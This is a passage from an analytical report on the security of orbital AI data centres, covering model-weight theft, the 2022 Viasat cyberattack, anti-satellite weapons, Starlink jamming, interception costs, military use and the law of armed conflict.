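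Orbit therefore nearly eliminates one category of threat and reduces two others. Forethought's claim that it also removes almost all insider threats is too strong. A technician can no longer walk up to the server, but an engineer with permission to load models onto the satellite can still misuse that permission.

Other copies of the model are a bigger problem. A developer that trains a model on the ground and sends it to orbit has weights in both places, and a thief will choose the easier target. Forethought suggests launching the satellites without weights, then either training in orbit or uploading the weights over an encrypted link, and never sending the weights down to Earth. Only training in orbit would avoid a copy on the ground, and today's laser links are too slow to train frontier models there.

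Putting a data centre in orbit does even less to protect a developer's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people, and that people can reveal some of it in a brief conversation.

### The strictest standard and the link to the ground

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of the SL5 requirements, would have developers keep model weights in a single facility, on a network with no outside connection, and move large amounts of data out only on encrypted physical media. An orbital data centre could hardly comply, because although it might launch with its first model on board, every later one would have to arrive by laser or radio. The draft does not settle whether anybody can secure long-distance links against a state, even with several encryption devices in a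 row.

The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the protected area, which would suit some satellites well. Over a Starlink downlink, a thief could take a trillion-parameter model in about 13 minutes. If the hardware allowed only 10 megabits per second, the theft would take more than 18 days, but the satellite could still send about 300,000 tokens of text per second. RAND's experts disagreed about how useful such limits are and how much they would disrupt normal work. The limits would not work on individual satellites that train a model together, because those satellites must exchange data quickly.

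### What the attack on Viasat showed

The best-known attack on a satellite service targeted equipment on the ground, not the satellite. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that received internet from KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers exploited a wrongly configured VPN appliance, a device that gives staff remote access, and moved through the network to the part that manages the modems. They then sent genuine management commands that overwrote key data in the modems' memory.

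According to The Stack, KA-SAT provided internet to Ukrainian military and police units, and the attack also left the operators of more than 5,800 German wind turbines without remote monitoring. Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had accessed customers' data.

An attacker with the same access to an orbital data centre could switch off its computers, wipe their software or order them to send out the weights. Encrypting the link would not help, because the commands would come from the operator's own system. The operator could require two people to approve dangerous commands and use chips that run only signed software. These measures matter more in orbit than on the ground, because an operator cannot ship a replacement computer to a satellite the way Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The backup radio that the FCC licensed for Starmind could help SpaceX regain control,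 though it would also give attackers another way in.

Cyber attacks on the space sector are common. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) counts 161 in the war between Russia and Ukraine up to March 2025.

### Weapons against satellites

Thirteen countries are developing counterspace capabilities, meaning ways to disrupt or destroy satellites or their links, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). States have used only the non-destructive kinds in active conflicts.

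| Threat | Effect on an orbital data centre | Reversible? | Debris | Harm to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Cuts off users or ground stations while it lasts | Yes | None | Low, but the jammer reveals its position |
| Cyberattack | Could disable many satellites at once | Often | None, unless satellites drift out of control | Low |
| Laser or microwave beam | Blinds sensors or damages electronics | Depends on its strength | Little or none | Low |
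| Approaching satellite | Disables or damages one satellite at a time | Sometimes | From none to a great deal | Ties up a spacecraft |
| Missile | Destroys one satellite and endangers its neighbours | No | A great deal | High for a state with satellites nearby |
| Nuclear explosion | Damages electronics across a wide region of orbit | No | Dead satellites that cannot dodge | Very high |

A missile strike on a satellite does lasting damage because the fragments stay in orbit. Anti-satellite tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 remain. China's 2007 test, at about 860 km, produced more than 3,000 of them. Fragments can last for decades at that altitude, and SpaceX's sample layout has dense orbits both above and below it. Tight formations would be especially vulnerable, since a hit on one of Google's proposed satellites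 would scatter fragments among 80 others within about a kilometre. By contrast, an attack on a ground data centre usually affects a limited area, according to the Lowy Institute.

Debris from a Chinese attack would also endanger China's own projects, because Orbital Chenguang wants to build data centres at 700 to 800 km. A state with few satellites has less to lose, and Forethought warns that such a state could threaten to fill a whole altitude band with debris.

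A nuclear explosion would affect even more satellites. It would damage some at once, and charged particles trapped in the Earth's magnetic field would wear down others for months. Google's AI chips comfortably tolerate the natural radiation at 550 km but might not survive the higher dose after an explosion. The Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* covers Russia's work on a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Such a weapon would disable Russian and Chinese satellites along with American ones.

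Satellites that approach others can attack more selectively. Two Chinese spacecraft docked and undocked in the second half of 2025, and Samson and Brett report that one probably refuelled the other. A spacecraft could use the same techniques to grab or disable an enemy satellite. France, Germany, India and Japan are interested in "bodyguard" satellites to protect valuable spacecraft. These make sense for a data centre built from a few large modules, but not for one built from thousands of small ones.

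### Jamming against Starlink

Starlink is the closest working example of the network Starmind would use, and both Russia and Iran have tried to jam it. Russia's first attempts in 2022 had little lasting effect because SpaceX changed the software. In 2026 Russia began using a more powerful system, Volna Kupol Garant. A Ukrainian defence adviser said that each system destabilises the connection over about 20 square kilometres, and that Ukraine had detected about ten (Hunder, 2026, *Russia tries to jam Musk’s Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones*). Ukrainian drones destroyed one within hours of its discovery.

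In August, Russian state media announced mass production of an electronic warfare system to counter Starlink, although analysts consider its abilities overstated, according to The Insider's *Russia launches mass production of electronic warfare systems to counter Starlink* (2026). Mukhina's *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers* (2026) reports that by November Russia was fielding more jammers and camouflaging them. Most of this information comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in reporting successful strikes.

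In January 2026 Iran disrupted Starlink during protests, partly by broadcasting false GPS signals, which interfere with terminals because they need to know their position to aim their antennas. Forethought reports that more than 80 per cent of data packets were lost and that SpaceX reduced the loss to about 10 per cent in some areas, but the evidence for these figures is thin. Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* attributes the 80 per cent figure to anonymous users. bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026) describes data from one terminal, which had a steady loss of 20 per cent over 24 minutes. The 10 per cent figure comes from an Iranian user group, which credited a software update, The Washington Times (2026) reports. These reports suggest that the service deteriorated and partly recovered, but they don't establish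 by how much.

Jamming of this kind would cut off some of an orbital data centre's users but leave its computers running. Each jammer would cover 20 square kilometres, so an enemy would need about 30,000 of them to cover a country the size of Ukraine. It would do better to jam or bomb the ground stations, but the operator could then send traffic through stations elsewhere. Lasers between satellites are very hard to jam because their beams are narrow.

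The operator can interrupt the service much more easily than an enemy can. Musk has cut Russian forces off from Starlink. In October, speed restrictions affected Starlink's military package in Ukraine. Ukraine intercepted about 74 per cent of Russian jet drones, down from 77 per cent, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). The restrictions may not have caused that drop, and Ukraine's defences clearly kept working.

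### What it costs to shoot down a computing satellite

Forethought argues that defenders have the advantage because an anti-satellite missile costs tens of millions of dollars and a satellite costs only a few million. That satellite price fits communication satellites such as Starlink's, but a satellite full of AI chips can cost much more.

ADA Space's orders average about $4.4 million per satellite, though the satellites it launched in 2025 have far less computing power than one Nvidia rack. Estimates for a 120-kilowatt satellite like SpaceX's AI1 range from $4.2 million to $19 million. The lower estimate uses Forethought's figure of $35 billion per gigawatt and includes $3.1 million for chips. The higher one uses another Forethought figure, about $9 million for the chips in one satellite, and adds $2.6 million for the rest of the satellite, at NSDPI's $22 per watt, and $7.4 million for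 launch at today's price.

The table assumes that an interceptor costs $30 million.

| Target | Cost to replace | Interceptor's price compared with the target's |
|---|---|---|
| Communication satellite (assumed price) | $2 million | 15 times |
| ADA Space satellite, average order | $4.4 million | 7 times |
| 120-kilowatt satellite, cheap launch and chips | $4.2 million | 7 times |
| 120-kilowatt satellite, expensive chips and today's launch price | $19 million | 1.6 times |
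| Starcloud's planned 40-megawatt module | $1.4 billion | 2 per cent |

The defender's advantage therefore shrinks as satellites become more powerful, and with large modules the attacker has the advantage. Starcloud's design would concentrate $1.4 billion in a target that could not dodge quickly.

Debris weakens the defender's advantage further. If one missile destroyed eight satellites costing $4.2 million each, directly or through fragments, the defender would lose more than the attacker had spent. If each satellite cost $19 million, losing two would be enough. The defender may also be unable to buy new chips quickly at any price.

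A large fleet of small satellites would still be hard to destroy one by one. Destroying a tenth of a 10,000-satellite fleet would take 1,000 interceptors and $30 billion. SpaceX could replace the lost satellites with about 40 Starship flights, if each carried 26. An attacker would do more damage with a cyberattack that reached every satellite or a strike on the launch sites. Without launch sites, the fleet would shrink by about a fifth each year. But bombing a launch site in Texas would be an attack on American soil, which is much riskier than destroying an uncrewed satellite.

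### Military customers

The US military is spending heavily on satellites that could use AI, but no public contract shows it buying capacity in an orbital data centre. Its largest relevant project is Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system with interceptors in orbit. The Journal of Space Commerce's *Orbital Data Centers, Golden Dome OTAs and a European Space Act Update* reports that 12 companies, including SpaceX, share $3.2 billion in agreements to develop prototype interceptors. The US Space Force separately awarded $4.16 billion in May 2026 for satellites that track airborne threats.

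Both projects have a plausible use for computing in orbit. An interceptor has only minutes to hit a missile while its engines are burning, so sending sensor data to the ground and waiting for an answer wastes time. The Journal of Space Commerce takes the choice of Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, as a sign that the military wants software to help decide when to intercept. Such software would need a modest computer near the sensor, not a gigawatt of general AI capacity.

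For now, the military programmes may delay orbital data centres because the programmes need the same radiation-tolerant solar cells as Muon Space, an American company that plans to deliver its first data centre spacecraft in 2028. The resulting shortage could set projects back by 12 to 18 months.

The evidence that China's computing constellations serve its armed forces is circumstantial. The Three-Body satellites can detect a fire in their own images, and similar software could detect warships. CASC, which plans gigawatt-scale computing, also builds ballistic missiles. In 2020 the US Commerce Department put Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, which runs the Tiansuan constellation, on its Entity List for allegedly helping to develop advanced weapons. The armed forces could therefore use the satellites and have links to some of their sponsors, but no published contract or military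 order shows that they do use them. The evidence of military ties is stronger for SpaceX, which has a public contract for missile defence.

### When a satellite becomes a lawful target

Commercial ownership does not protect a satellite in war. *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes growing concern that states will treat commercial space systems as legitimate targets. A Russian diplomat told the United Nations in 2022 that such systems might be legitimate targets.

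The main rule is Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It defines an object as a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Russia and China have joined the protocol, and the United States accepts this definition although it has not joined.

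A satellite that ran an army's targeting software would meet the test even if most of its customers were civilians, but one that only processed queries from hospitals would not. Running a defence ministry's payroll would probably not be enough either, because payroll contributes too little to military action.

The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive compared with the military advantage. This includes harm from fragments that could destroy weather or communication satellites. Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of a digital service counts by itself, but deaths that it foreseeably causes in hospitals do count. If several methods would bring a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the least harmful one, so it might lawfully jam a satellite that it could not lawfully blow up.

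In a large constellation, an attacker may not know which satellite is doing the military work. Software could move a task to another satellite within seconds, and destroying the first would then bring no advantage. An attacker might claim the whole network as its target, but would have to count the harm to all the network's civilian users. The Lowy Institute wants international law to distinguish, where possible, between systems that directly support military activities and civilian ones. Operators could help by reserving particular satellites for military customers, which would make those satellites easier to find but keep the others safer.

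### Whether dependence on orbital AI restrains or hastens escalation

States already interfere with each other's satellites without going to war over it. Britain's air force has jammed adversaries' satellites over the past year, partly to protect its nuclear deterrent, according to *Royal Air Force Secretly Jamming Adversary Satellites Over Past Year* (Gray, 2026). Jamming leaves no wreckage, and both sides can keep it secret.

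Dependence on orbital AI could make states more reluctant to attack the satellites that run it. If banks and hospitals in many countries used the same satellites, an attacker would make enemies of states outside the conflict. An enemy would also have less reason to strike a fleet that could keep working after losing a few satellites.

Relying on a small number of satellites for missile defence or targeting could make war more likely. The enemy would gain most by destroying them at the start of a war, and their owner, knowing this, might strike first. The risk would be greatest if the satellites also helped to warn of a nuclear attack, because their loss could look like the beginning of one. Leaders might also order an attack on satellites too readily because it kills nobody directly.

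A failure is more dangerous when its cause is uncertain. In February 2022 a geomagnetic storm brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites. If a military computing fleet failed in a crisis, its owner might have only hours to decide whether the cause was the Sun, a software fault or an enemy. The Lowy Institute calls for ways to establish quickly whether such an event is deliberate. Such methods would help only if the owner could wait for the answer, and waiting would be safer if its forces had enough computers on the ground to keep working.
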